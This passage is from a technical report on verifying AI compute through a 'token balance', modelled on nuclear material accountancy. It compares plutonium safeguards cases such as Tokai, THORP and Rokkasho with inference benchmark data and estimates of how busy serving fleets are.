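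A large plant falls far short of this. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium. Shirley Johnson, who had headed the IAEA's safeguards project there, pointed out in 2009 that an uncertainty of 1% comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Multiplying by 3.29 gives 263 kg, so a year's balance would reliably detect a loss only if it reached about 33 bombs' worth. Kuperman and colleagues give 246 kg for a plant of this size, which the same formula gives if the fuel contains 0.93% plutonium instead of 1%.

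The 1% and 8 kg figures come from the IAEA, and the 8,000 kg figure comes from Johnson. At that throughput, a state that removed 8 kg would raise the average MUF by only a tenth of σ and the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. Reliably detecting the loss of 8 kg would require measurements accurate to 0.03%.

Faced with this, the IAEA adopted a looser "accountancy verification goal" based on what instruments could detect. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency should have designed safeguards to meet the original goal instead of loosening it. They have a point, though no large reprocessing plant could have met that goal.

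More frequent balances would help. In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT showed that weekly inventories could in principle reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity. A week's plutonium at Rokkasho is about 154 kg, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg, within the 2.4 kg limit. But a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to use instruments to estimate the material still moving through the pipes. At Rokkasho, one such system had a total uncertainty of 6%.

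Weekly balances are also poor at detecting a slow loss, which can stay within the noise of each balance. Inspectors therefore track the running total as well, which the IAEA calls cumulative MUF. Systematic errors accumulate in this total along with any real loss, as they do in a token balance carried over from month to month.

### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Since accountancy cannot meet the goal at large plants, the IAEA also uses containment and surveillance, which don't depend on weighing material. Its 2001 glossary describes accountancy as the measure of fundamental importance and these two as important complements. An inspector seals a tank or container and checks at the next visit that the seal is unbroken, which avoids measuring the contents again. Cameras monitor the storage ponds and the route by which used fuel enters the plant.

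Kuperman and colleagues note that much of a reprocessing plant is a maze of pipes, valves and pumps that cameras and seals cannot cover. Inspectors also visit at short notice on random dates, and they may be present continuously at plants that handle a lot of plutonium. Johnson thought the random visits could provide much of the extra assurance that a 1% balance could not.

Inspectors need both kinds of method because a loss can be hidden in two ways. In what the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for), the records are accurate and the missing material shows up in the balance, but the uncertainty is large enough to mask it. In "diversion into D", someone has falsified the records so that the balance closes. Inspectors can find that loss only by measuring containers themselves and checking for a difference, D, from the operator's figures.

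The corresponding problems in a token balance are a covert training run small enough to fit within the uncertainty about serving speed, and an inflated token count. Better calculations might expose the covert run but could not expose the inflated count.

The IAEA also watches for "MUF tuners", entries such as waste and discarded material that an operator can use to adjust the balance if nobody verifies them. The equivalents in a token balance are the state's own entries for idle chips and other permitted work.

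Inspectors also need enough access to see the equipment. In 2004 Brazil kept large parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings to protect its technology, until Brazil and the IAEA agreed on access later that year. AI companies would presumably be at least as protective of their data centres.

### Tokai, Japan

In January 2003 the Japanese government announced that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had, since opening in 1977, extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected. The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003) reported the figure and the government's denial that anyone had illicitly removed plutonium. The shortfall was about 25 significant quantities, and nearly 3% of the plutonium that should have passed through the plant.

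The expected amount of plutonium is the weak part of this comparison because it was an estimate of how much the fuel had produced in the reactor. The government blamed the discrepancy on the difficulty of making that estimate. A verifier who calculates how many chip-hours a state's declared tokens should have taken would rely on an estimate in much the same way.

By April the government had reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg. It attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay in storage and 12 kg to the metal tubes that had held the fuel (The Japan Times, *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised*, 2003).

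According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the waste tanks at random, and in 1998 it passed on results that differed from the operator's declarations. Further studies while the plant was shut improved the operator's methods of analysis. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's head, said he remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

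Kuperman and colleagues doubt that the revised figures can be as precise as they look, because plutonium in waste and old fuel tubes is hard to measure. Even if one accepts them, 59 kg is about 0.8% of the plant's lifetime throughput. That is statistically ordinary, since it is below the IAEA's 1% standard for a single balance, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. Nothing suggests that anyone took it, but the balance could not have ruled that out, and ElBaradei's confidence must have rested largely on what his inspectors had seen and measured since 1977.

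At a second Tokai plant, which made reactor fuel from plutonium oxide, powder stuck to the insides of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium, and by 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. An instrument could estimate the amount of stuck powder without anyone opening the boxes, but the overall uncertainty was about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity.

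The agency wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the powder directly. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. The operator then shut the plant, replaced the old gloveboxes and recovered the powder, at a cost of $100 million. The dispute could be resolved because the plutonium was still in the building, and in November 1996 the operator announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

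### THORP, Sellafield

On 20 April 2005 the operator of the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP), at Sellafield in north-west England, learned that a broken pipe had spilled 83,000 litres of dissolved nuclear fuel onto the floor of a sealed cell. Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* gives the safety regulator's figures for the contents, 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium. Kuperman and colleagues give 19 tonnes and 190 kg. Although the spill was by then visible on camera, the two plutonium figures differ by nearly four significant quantities.

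The leak had been running for at least eight months. Safety instruments should have caught it within days. A float had stuck in the gauge that measured liquid on the cell floor, and staff had learned to ignore the gauge's low-level alarm, which had been on for 85% of the time since 2000. A sample from August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, and nobody followed it up, partly because two teams were unsure whose job it was.

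The accounts revealed the leak. The broken pipe fed the tank where the operator weighed the dissolved fuel and measured its plutonium, so less plutonium was arriving than the fuel's suppliers had declared. The company's safeguards staff noticed the difference in March 2005, and a camera showed the leaked liquid a month later. Livens and Bodel stress that nobody had intended the accounts to monitor the plant. The figures for each batch of work could take more than a month to produce.

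Accountancy found a large loss that every other system had missed, but it took eight months, many times the one month that the IAEA's timeliness goal allows for separated plutonium. Euratom, the European nuclear agency responsible for safeguards at THORP, has matching timeliness criteria. Four years earlier, a team from Euratom and the operator had described near-real-time accountancy at THORP as "fully operational".

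The accountancy figures could not show whether the material had leaked or been stolen. A camera revealed a leak, and in May 2005 the operator pumped the liquid back into the plant.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

The third case involves no nuclear material, but it shows most clearly how governments can misuse an unexplained balance. In 1988 Iraq imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories culture bacteria, although its hospitals used less than 200 kg a year. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up to disarm Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, found the imports in suppliers' records. It could account for about 22 tonnes, which left 17 tonnes missing.

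Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to the provinces, where rioters destroyed it after the war. UNSCOM did not believe this and reported the gap to the Security Council in April 1995. In July Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents. In August, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected, it admitted that it had also loaded them into bombs and missile warheads.

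The inference was sound because the gap was far larger than any innocent use could explain. Seventeen tonnes would have supplied the hospitals for at least 85 years, too much to result from any plausible error in estimating their demand.

Iraq then said that it had destroyed its stocks in 1991, in secret and without proper records. Inspectors could not confirm how much it had made or destroyed. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq had declared 8,500 litres of anthrax while UNSCOM estimated that it could have produced 25,000. Nine days later Hans Blix, the chief UN inspector, warned the Council against concluding that items existed because they were unaccounted for, though he did not rule out that they did. The United States and its allies invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country afterwards,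 found no stockpiles and judged that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological agents in 1991 and 1992.

The 25,000 litres was an estimate of what Iraq could have made with its materials and equipment. Multiplying unexplained chip-hours by a training speed likewise gives an upper limit on what a state could have done. This limit is useful for deciding where to look, but quoting it as the amount of training that took place would repeat the mistake made with the Iraq estimate in 2003.

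### Plutonium and compute compared

Unexplained compute is calculated much like MUF but behaves differently. The table's compute figures come from the example fleet of 100,000 accelerators over thirty days, with the same illustrative errors as before.

| | Plutonium | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| If nobody uses it | It stays where it is, apart from slow decay | It is gone when the hour ends |
| Measuring it again | Possible years later | Possible only from records made at the time |
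| Conversion between forms | A kilogram is a kilogram in fuel, powder or waste | Chip-hours per token vary with model, software and speed |
| Honest remainder | Averages zero | Depends on the efficiency the verifier presumes |
| Typical σ | 1% of the plutonium handled | About 12% of installed chip-hours |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg, or 0.1% of a year's throughput at Rokkasho | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1% to 10% of a month's chip-hours |

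Plutonium is conserved, so if 69 kg is missing from the accounts, it is still somewhere, and an inspector with enough money and time can usually look for it. Such searches explained the losses at Tokai, where plutonium was held up in gloveboxes, and at THORP, where it had spilled. The same happened at a plutonium fuel plant in Cadarache, France, after it closed in 2004. The operator expected to find about 8 kg stuck in the equipment, but two weeks into the clean-up workers had collected 22 kg and the projected total was 39 kg.

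Inspectors can recover and measure plutonium left in a glovebox, but they cannot do the same for past computation. A chip that stood idle last Tuesday looks the same today as one that trained a model. The trained model's weights survive, but a state can copy them onto a few disks and keep them anywhere. As with Iraq's destroyed anthrax, the state cannot easily prove its innocence afterwards, even if it wants to.

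Records made at the time can partly make up for this. Power readings, traffic logs and stored samples of prompts and answers would give the verifier something to measure again. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of serving the traffic, so privacy is a bigger obstacle than money. They suggest keeping the data briefly, perhaps for days, which protects users but limits how far back an investigation can go.

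σ is much worse for compute than for plutonium because there is no fixed exchange rate between tokens and chip-hours. The chip-hours behind a million tokens can differ severalfold between two honest operators, whereas a measurement of the plutonium in a drum holds in any plant. In the example fleet, σ is about 9 million chip-hours, so 3.29σ is about 30 million, or 41% of the fleet's total capacity. At the 40% of peak assumed for covert training, that is enough for 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and smaller runs would often go undetected.

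Yet the verifier's job is easier than the nuclear one in relative terms, at least for a fleet of this size. Inspectors at Rokkasho are looking for a thousandth of the year's plutonium, while the verifier of the example fleet is looking for between a hundredth and a tenth of the month's capacity. If a token balance could reach the 1% uncertainty that the IAEA expects of a reprocessing plant, it would reliably detect runs above about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough for the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but not for a ban at 10²⁴. With a million accelerators, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be about a thousandth of a month's capacity, the same fraction that inspectors look for at Rokkasho.

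The 3.29σ rule also assumes that an honest state's balance averages zero. This is roughly true for plutonium, but not for tokens when the verifier presumes high efficiency. Comparing each balance with the state's earlier ones would avoid this problem, but inspectors would first have to watch the fleet closely for long enough to trust the starting figure.

The timeliness standard in nuclear accountancy is hard to apply to AI chips. The nearest equivalent of the time needed to turn plutonium into weapon parts is the length of the training run. In the example fleet, half the chips could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six days, so a monthly balance would come after the run had ended. A verifier who wanted to stop a run would need meters or inspectors on site. The balance could still deter a state that expects to be penalized afterwards.

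Chips are the exception, because they are objects and a verifier can count them exactly. The registered accelerators in a declared data centre resemble the IAEA's countable items, for which the expected discrepancy is zero and a missing one needs an explanation. The verifier need not count them all. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items declared, β is the accepted chance of missing the problem, and D is the number of missing items that would matter. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month takes about 9,600 of the example's chips. If that many had left a declared stock of 100,000 for a hidden site, checking 32 chosen at random would find at least one gap with 95% probability. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 960 chips, the number is 312. The formula assumes that an inspector can always recognise a missing or fake chip.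 It also says nothing about what the chips that are present have been doing.

Compute still suits accounting better than any other input to AI. Baker and colleagues compare it with data, algorithms, researchers, electricity and water, and find that AI chips are both fairly specialised and physically large. Datasets and algorithms fit on a disk, and electricity and water have many other uses.

Counting early also matters, because every balance depends on its opening inventory. Siegel, Steinbruner and Gallagher (2014), in *Comprehensive nuclear material accounting*, trace the poor state of the world's nuclear accounts to governments that produced material for decades without pooling their records. The resulting uncertainty in global stocks is equivalent to many thousands of weapons, and they expect it to persist for decades. States have been buying AI chips in very large numbers for only a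 few years, and the manufacturers still have the sales records, so a register would be easier to set up now than after another ten years of resale and scrapping.

### Following up a gap

The IAEA first tests whether measurement error could explain material unaccounted for (MUF) and whether the trend over several periods looks normal. It does not treat a MUF as a violation. Inspectors check the operator's books against its operating records and the state's reports, because many gaps turn out to be clerical. Possible "anomalies" include unexplained inconsistencies involving at least one significant quantity, a refusal to admit inspectors, and a broken seal.

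A common next step is to take the physical inventory again, which the IAEA describes as time-consuming and costly. If the state's explanations and routine inspections do not resolve the question, the IAEA can call for a special inspection, with access to more places or more information than usual. It must consult the state first, and its standard agreement has a separate provision for cases in which the state must act urgently.

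Resolving a discrepancy can take a long time even for small amounts. In 2011 inspectors at a laboratory in Iran found a difference of 19.8 kg between the natural uranium the operator had declared and what they measured. Iran's clarifications had reduced the difference a year later, but it was still unresolved in early 2013. The process can take years even in a state on good terms with the agency, as it did at both plants at Tokai.

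Baker and colleagues propose a similar series of escalating responses to ambiguous findings about AI, from clarification up to a pause. The step after clarification is a focused investigation, in which the verifier would apply its ordinary methods more intensively to the doubtful area, by checking a larger random sample of chips or declared work, or by interviewing more staff. Because these investigations are expensive, Baker and colleagues expect that states wanting to avoid them will keep better records.

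More intrusive access mostly means releasing more information. An automated test of a state's confidential data would normally return only a yes or a no. The verifier could ask for somewhat more, perhaps kilobytes, which is far too little to carry a model's weights but could leak an algorithm or some users' data. The two sides could also let more people read the state's declarations, starting with the state's own relevant employees, who may already have access and could spot a false declaration. The most intrusive option at this level would be to let the verifier's staff read the state's code, which would end confidentiality.

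They also suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to discourage a state from building up a large violation out of several ambiguous ones. This fits a token balance badly, because honest states would also trigger alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest state reporting monthly would trigger one about every twenty months. If it reported separately for a hundred data centres, to give finer-grained totals, it would trigger about five a month. The verifier could raise the alarm threshold until all hundred together gave a false alarm only one month in twenty, but the smallest loss reliably detectable in each balance would then rise from 3.3σ to 4.9σ.

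Kuperman and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore alarms or switch the systems off, and the gauge at THORP is a good example. A sensible agreement would therefore impose a serious penalty for refusing to explain the remainder, but none for the remainder itself. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear practice others may presume that a state which will not cooperate has broken the rules, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

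If the verifier asked a state to explain a gap in a token balance, the state could provide maintenance logs, electricity bills or proof that the chips were idle. If its answers were inadequate, the verifier would visit the data centres with the largest gaps and rerun stored samples of their declared work.

The pause is the weakest step for compute. If the training run had already finished, switching off the declared clusters would come too late, because the state could use the weights on other machines.

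## Benchmarks of how many tokens an accelerator can serve

The token balance depends heavily on how many tokens each of the state's chips serves in an hour, which the state does not declare. Chip makers and research firms publish measurements of this rate. For large models on recent chips, their results range from about 40 to nearly 9,000 tokens a second per chip, and much of that range comes from how the operator chooses to run the service.

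### Why writing takes longer than reading

An H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory, according to *Chip Specifications*, a reference page from the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis. It therefore has to do about 295 operations for every byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy.

A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip does about two operations with it per token, or one per byte. When the chip reads a 1,000-token prompt, it loads each weight once and does 1,000 operations per byte, more than enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. When it writes an answer, it reloads the weights for every token and does one operation per byte, so its MFU cannot exceed 1 in 295, or about 0.3%.

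Batching 30 users' requests together raises this ceiling to 10%, because the chip loads the weights once to write 30 tokens. The real figure is lower, because this calculation leaves out the KV cache (key-value cache), which holds intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. The chip has to read this cache for each new token, and batching does not reduce these reads per token because each conversation has its own cache. IntuitionLabs' *GPU Inference Performance* (2026), a consultancy's guide, concludes that throughput depends on the balance of reading and writing, so neither peak FLOP nor memory bandwidth predicts it alone.

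### What an operator can change

A step that handles more requests takes longer, so bigger batches give each user a slower answer. In one configuration described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200, a 30-fold spread for one model on one kind of chip. Even 25 tokens a second is faster than most people read, but some users, especially those running software agents, pay extra for more speed.

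Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives a similar pair of results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens a second. Each user got 32 tokens a second, and nine out of ten answers began within 9.2 seconds. With five requests, the system generated 804 tokens a second, about a sixtieth as many, but each user got 161, and nine out of ten answers began within 0.2 seconds.

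Some operators give a whole server to one request at a time. SemiAnalysis tested TileRT, software built for this purpose, by running GLM-5, a large Chinese model, on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. One user received 340 tokens a second, or about 43 per chip. The server must read about 42 gigabytes of GLM-5's 8-bit weights for each token and can read 64,000 gigabytes a second, so memory bandwidth alone would allow about 1,500 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis attributes the gap to delays in starting and synchronising many small pieces of work. Xiaomi and GLM-5's developer, Z.ai, already sell fast services that run on TileRT.

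Rounding the weights from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers halves the data the chip has to read but may reduce accuracy. For GLM-5 with short prompts, the fastest conventional software reached 256 tokens a second per user with 4-bit numbers and 136 with 8-bit ones.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate batching because different requests in a batch often need different experts. GLM-5, for example, has 744 billion parameters, of which about 42 billion are active for any one token. If requests were spread evenly across experts, a batch of about 18 would use each expert once per step on average, and requests would share much of the work of loading expert weights only in batches well beyond that size. Operators get around this by spreading the experts over many linked chips, so that each chip holds a few experts and runs them for all requests. SemiWiki, a semiconductor forum, reports that racks of 72 linked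 Nvidia Blackwell chips achieved up to about 100 times the throughput of H100s on DeepSeek-R1 at high response speeds, and attributes much of the gain to this technique.

In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. If three guesses are right, the chip produces at least three tokens while reading the large model's weights once. Some models have built-in layers that do the guessing, and Nvidia (2026) lists this among the optimisations behind its latest results with Alibaba's Qwen. The chip also does arithmetic on guesses that it then throws away, which is an exception to the rule that inference performs only the operations it needs. A verifier who estimates operations from power readings would have to allow for this extra arithmetic.

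Long conversations slow a chip down because their KV caches fill memory that could hold more requests. The size of the slowdown depends on the model's design. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, compresses earlier text into a fixed-size state in about three-quarters of its layers, so in those layers the compute needed to generate a token does not grow with the conversation.

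Prompt caching has the largest effect on input. When a prompt begins with text that the system has already processed, the system can reuse the stored KV cache instead of processing that text again. A coding agent resends its entire history at every step, so nearly all of each prompt has been processed before. In the recorded coding sessions that SemiAnalysis uses for testing, the median prompt length is 140,000 tokens and the median best possible cache rate is 99.2%. At that rate, a chip would process only about 1,100 of the 140,000 tokens. A state that declares 140,000 input tokens may therefore have done less than a hundredth of the work needed to process them without a cache.

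### Results from 2026

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs MLPerf Inference, the best-known set of benchmarks. In its offline scenario, the system receives all requests at the start and can batch them freely. In the server scenario, requests arrive over time and the system must answer within a time limit. The interactive scenario sets tighter limits. For round 6.0, published in April 2026, MLCommons (2026) added an interactive version of its DeepSeek-R1 test and a new test with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI.

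Nvidia's best DeepSeek-R1 totals in that round were 2.49 million tokens a second offline, 1.56 million in the server scenario and 250,634 in the interactive one. The tenfold drop is only a rough guide to how much throughput falls when responses must be faster, since the totals may come from systems of different sizes. For GPT-OSS-120B, Nvidia's server total was higher than its offline total, which should not happen on a single system, because a time limit can only reduce the number of tokens it serves. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* also warns that the results are only partly comparable between companies, because each chose its own configurations and scenarios.

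The offline DeepSeek-R1 result is easier to use. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists 288 GB300s, the top model of the Blackwell generation, and the result works out to 8,661 tokens a second per chip. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, so this is about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, or roughly a quarter of the GB300's 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵. An operator with no deadlines and a well-studied model can evidently use much more of a chip's peak than the 8% to 15% in the example fleet.

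SemiAnalysis runs a rival benchmark, InferenceX, which began in October 2025 as InferenceMAX and now runs continuously on more than 1,000 Nvidia and AMD chips (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). Its older tests give every request the same length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra consider these tests unrepresentative of real traffic, which long sessions with software agents now dominate. In August 2026 they added a test that replays recorded coding sessions.

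MLCommons made a similar change in November with MLPerf Endpoints, which uses coding and business tasks. According to Nvidia, the median conversation in this test starts at about 30,000 tokens and reaches about 200,000 by the 300th response. The table lists the Kimi K3 results at a little over 50 tokens a second per user, alongside other published rates. Dividing 278 by a chip's tokens per second gives its chip-hours per million tokens.

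| Model and chips | Conditions | Output tokens per second per chip | Chip-hours per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, best Nvidia result of 2025 | Offline | 18,370 | 0.015 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 288 GB300s | Offline | 8,661 | 0.032 |
| Kimi K3, 32 Vera Rubin chips | Agent tasks, 50 tokens a second per user | 1,294 | 0.21 |
| Kimi K3, 48 GB300s | Agent tasks, 56 tokens a second per user | 46 | 6.0 |
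| GLM-5, 8 B200s running TileRT | One user at 340 tokens a second | 43 | 6.5 |

The Llama figure, from Nvidia's per-chip records of September 2025, is for a model with only 8 billion parameters.

On Kimi K3, a Vera Rubin chip generates 28 times as many tokens as a GB300. Yet HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), a Hungarian trade report on the September round, puts Vera Rubin only 95% ahead. The number of simultaneous requests probably explains most of the difference. To keep every user above 50 tokens a second on Kimi K3, the 48 GB300s could handle only one request per chip, so they gained almost nothing from batching. The 32 Vera Rubin chips handled 32 requests each. A slightly different speed requirement could change the ratio a lot.

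The gap is 28-fold per chip but 11-fold per kilowatt, because the Vera Rubin system had about 3.2 kilowatts of power per chip and the GB300 system had 1.25. Published comparisons often use units that don't help a verifier who is counting chip-hours. For example, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Google's newest TPU has up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on a Qwen model, but performance per dollar depends on prices as well as speed.

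Software matters about as much as the choice between neighbouring generations of chips, so a register that lists only chip models can rank systems in the wrong order. The startup doubleAI used its optimisation system to rewrite the serving software for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. Its *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program, on the same chips, and better results than any comparable published GB300 system. In the April round of MLPerf, Red Hat's B200 entry beat the best entry on the newer B300 by 50% in the server scenario for Qwen3-VL, a model that handles images and text.

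Different chips can also get similar benchmark results when they run similar software. SemiAnalysis found that AMD's chips matched Nvidia's in 8-bit tests when both ran the open-source program SGLang, with prompt processing and output generation on separate chips.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

SemiAnalysis tracked the serving performance of DeepSeek V4, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, from its release in 2026 and found that it improved 100-fold in 26 days. Much of the gain presumably came from engineers adapting software to an unfamiliar design, and no mature model would improve so fast. But a state that starts serving a new model in the first week of a month could easily end the month with a conversion rate many times better than its initial one.

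Throughput on established models also improves quickly. Nvidia reports that software alone raised the throughput of its GB300 systems by up to 2.7 times between the MLPerf rounds of September 2025 and April 2026. HardverFokusz.hu reports a further gain of up to 1.6 times by September 2026. If both gains applied to the same model, the same chips would serve 4.3 times as many tokens after a year. These are the largest gains in each round, so a typical gain would be smaller.

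Newer chips also serve more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic. Epoch AI's H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, but Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Epoch inference index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, reports that the world's capacity for serving agents grew 4.6-fold on that index, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. So each unit of peak arithmetic could serve about 1.8 times as much agent traffic as a year earlier, a gain that a verifier would have missed by converting chips to tokens by FLOP alone.

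Google's figure for energy per prompt has gone out of date in the same way. In August 2025 the company reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year before. It did not publish the number of tokens in that prompt, so outsiders could not convert the figure to energy per token even then. A year later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reported that Vera Rubin systems delivered up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt on coding agents. That is a vendor's best case, and the MLPerf figure of 11-fold at 50 tokens a second per user is a better guide, but either gain would make an energy figure from 2025 useless for a fleet of new chips.

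Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) started *InferenceMAX* because, they argue, software changes daily and tests run at one point in time soon go stale. A fixed conversion rate in an agreement would also go stale, and the error would grow in the state's favour as its software improved. Always applying the latest record, however, would penalise a state that was slow to install new software. The rate should therefore be dated and based on the software the state was actually running.

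### A range for converting tokens to chip-hours

If a state declares only token counts, a verifier has to allow for every plausible model and way of serving it. The table gives low, central and high conversion rates between tokens and chip capacity for a large model on GB300 chips.

| Per million declared tokens | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 40 billion | 100 billion | 200 billion |
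| Share of input from cache | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| MFU while reading | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Input, FLOP | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Input, chip-hours | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Output, FLOP | 8 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Output, chip-hours | 0.03 | 0.4 | 6 |

The FLOP figures assume 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, which is slightly low for long texts. They count no FLOP for cached tokens, although fetching a cache takes some time. Few AI companies publish the size of their best models, so the upper figure of 200 billion active parameters is a guess.

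The input chip-hours are calculated from the chip's peak speed because MLPerf and most other benchmarks report only output tokens. The low column uses 50%, the common MFU for training, because training's forward pass resembles reading a prompt. The other two MFU values are assumptions.

The low output figure was measured on DeepSeek-R1 offline, and the high one on Kimi K3 doing agent tasks. The Kimi K3 figure includes the time the chips spent reading new parts of the prompts, so adding the full compute for input would count some work twice. The central figure is the geometric mean of the two, or about 700 tokens a second per chip. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, that is an MFU of about 6%.

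For output, the FLOP range spans a factor of five and the chip-hour range a factor of 200. A verifier who knows the model can therefore estimate the FLOP quite well but know very little about how many chip-hours the work took.

An input token takes less chip time than an output token, but input can still take more chip time in total. In a coding session with a prompt of 140,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, the input takes 0.0056 chip-hours and the output 0.0004 by the central figures, a ratio of 14 to 1. At a cache rate of 99.2%, the input would take about 0.0001 chip-hours, less than the output. A verifier who does not know the cache rate cannot tell whether input or output took more chip time.

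### What a declaration would need to contain

The most valuable addition would be to split the input count into tokens the chips processed and tokens that came from a cache. Many AI companies charge less for cached tokens, so they already keep both counts. The split would remove most of the uncertainty about input without revealing anything about the model.

Response speed is the next factor to report, because it can change an accelerator's output by a factor of 30 or more. A state could report the tokens it served at different speeds, for example below 30 tokens a second per user, between 30 and 100, and above 100. An average would hide how much capacity the fastest responses use. A service that generates 90% of its tokens at the DeepSeek-R1 offline rate and 10% at the TileRT rate spends about 96% of its chip-hours on that 10%.

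For each model, the declaration should also give the number of active parameters, the number format, the type of chip that served it, the lengths of prompts and answers, and the typical number of simultaneous requests. States will find the number of active parameters the most sensitive. An inspector might accept a rounded figure for it, because an error of 10% there matters much less than not knowing whether the users were coding agents or people chatting.

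SemiAnalysis's agent benchmark suggests that operators could report such details without exposing their users. Its recorded sessions come from people who agreed to share their use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis's *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published version removes prompts, code and tool output but keeps each request's length, timing and amount of reused text. A state could produce the same kind of record for a random sample of its traffic. The verifier would then fill the sample with dummy text, replay it on a few trusted chips of the declared type and measure tokens per chip-hour. Dummy text would give misleading results for speculative decoding, whose speed depends on how predictable the text is, so the state would have to report how often the guessed tokens were right.

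If the verifier can run a replay on a model of the same design and size, the remaining range comes from software. doubleAI's result shows that software can still make a threefold difference on the same chip. A state could also supply slow software for the test, so the verifier should repeat it with the best public software. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable MFU for a given workload and cluster as an open research problem. Benchmarks already provide such estimates for popular open models, and Quilici and colleagues say that planning teams at several leading AI laboratories use their data. Proprietary models would still need their own tests, and a state would have to trust the verifier's hardware with the weights or supply a stand-in model with the same structure.

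## How busy working inference fleets are

A benchmark measures how fast a chip runs under a steady load. A working service has quiet hours, broken machines and models that hardly anyone uses, so over a month its chips serve fewer tokens than a benchmark would suggest. Few operators publish figures on how busy their chips are. The most detailed come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba and date from 2025.

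### One day at DeepSeek

In March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for serving its V3 and R1 models from noon on 27 February to noon the next day, Beijing time. They cover every request from its website, its app and other companies' software. The service read 608 billion tokens, 342 billion (56.3%) of them from a cache, and wrote 168 billion. It ran on nodes of eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and used 226.75 nodes on average and 278 at the peak. The average is 1,814 chips, or 43,536 chip-hours for the day.

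DeepSeek also published average speeds per node of 73,700 tokens a second for reading, including cached tokens, and 14,800 for writing. At those speeds, the day's reading would occupy 95.5 nodes and the writing 131.4, for a total of 226.9, almost exactly the average number in use. The speeds are therefore probably averages over all the time that nodes belonged to the service, including any lulls.

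| | Reading | Writing | Whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 608 billion | 168 billion | 776 billion |
| Chip-hours | about 18,300 | about 25,200 | 43,536 |
| Tokens per chip-hour | 33 million | 6.7 million | 17.8 million |
| Chip-hours per million tokens | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.056 |

For DeepSeek's traffic, the central conversion rates from the benchmarks (0.04 chip-hours per million tokens read and 0.4 per million written) give about 91,500 chip-hours, twice what it used. The low rates give 5,600 and the high rates 1.25 million. The central rates assume newer chips than DeepSeek's but a much larger model, so being off by a factor of two is fairly good.

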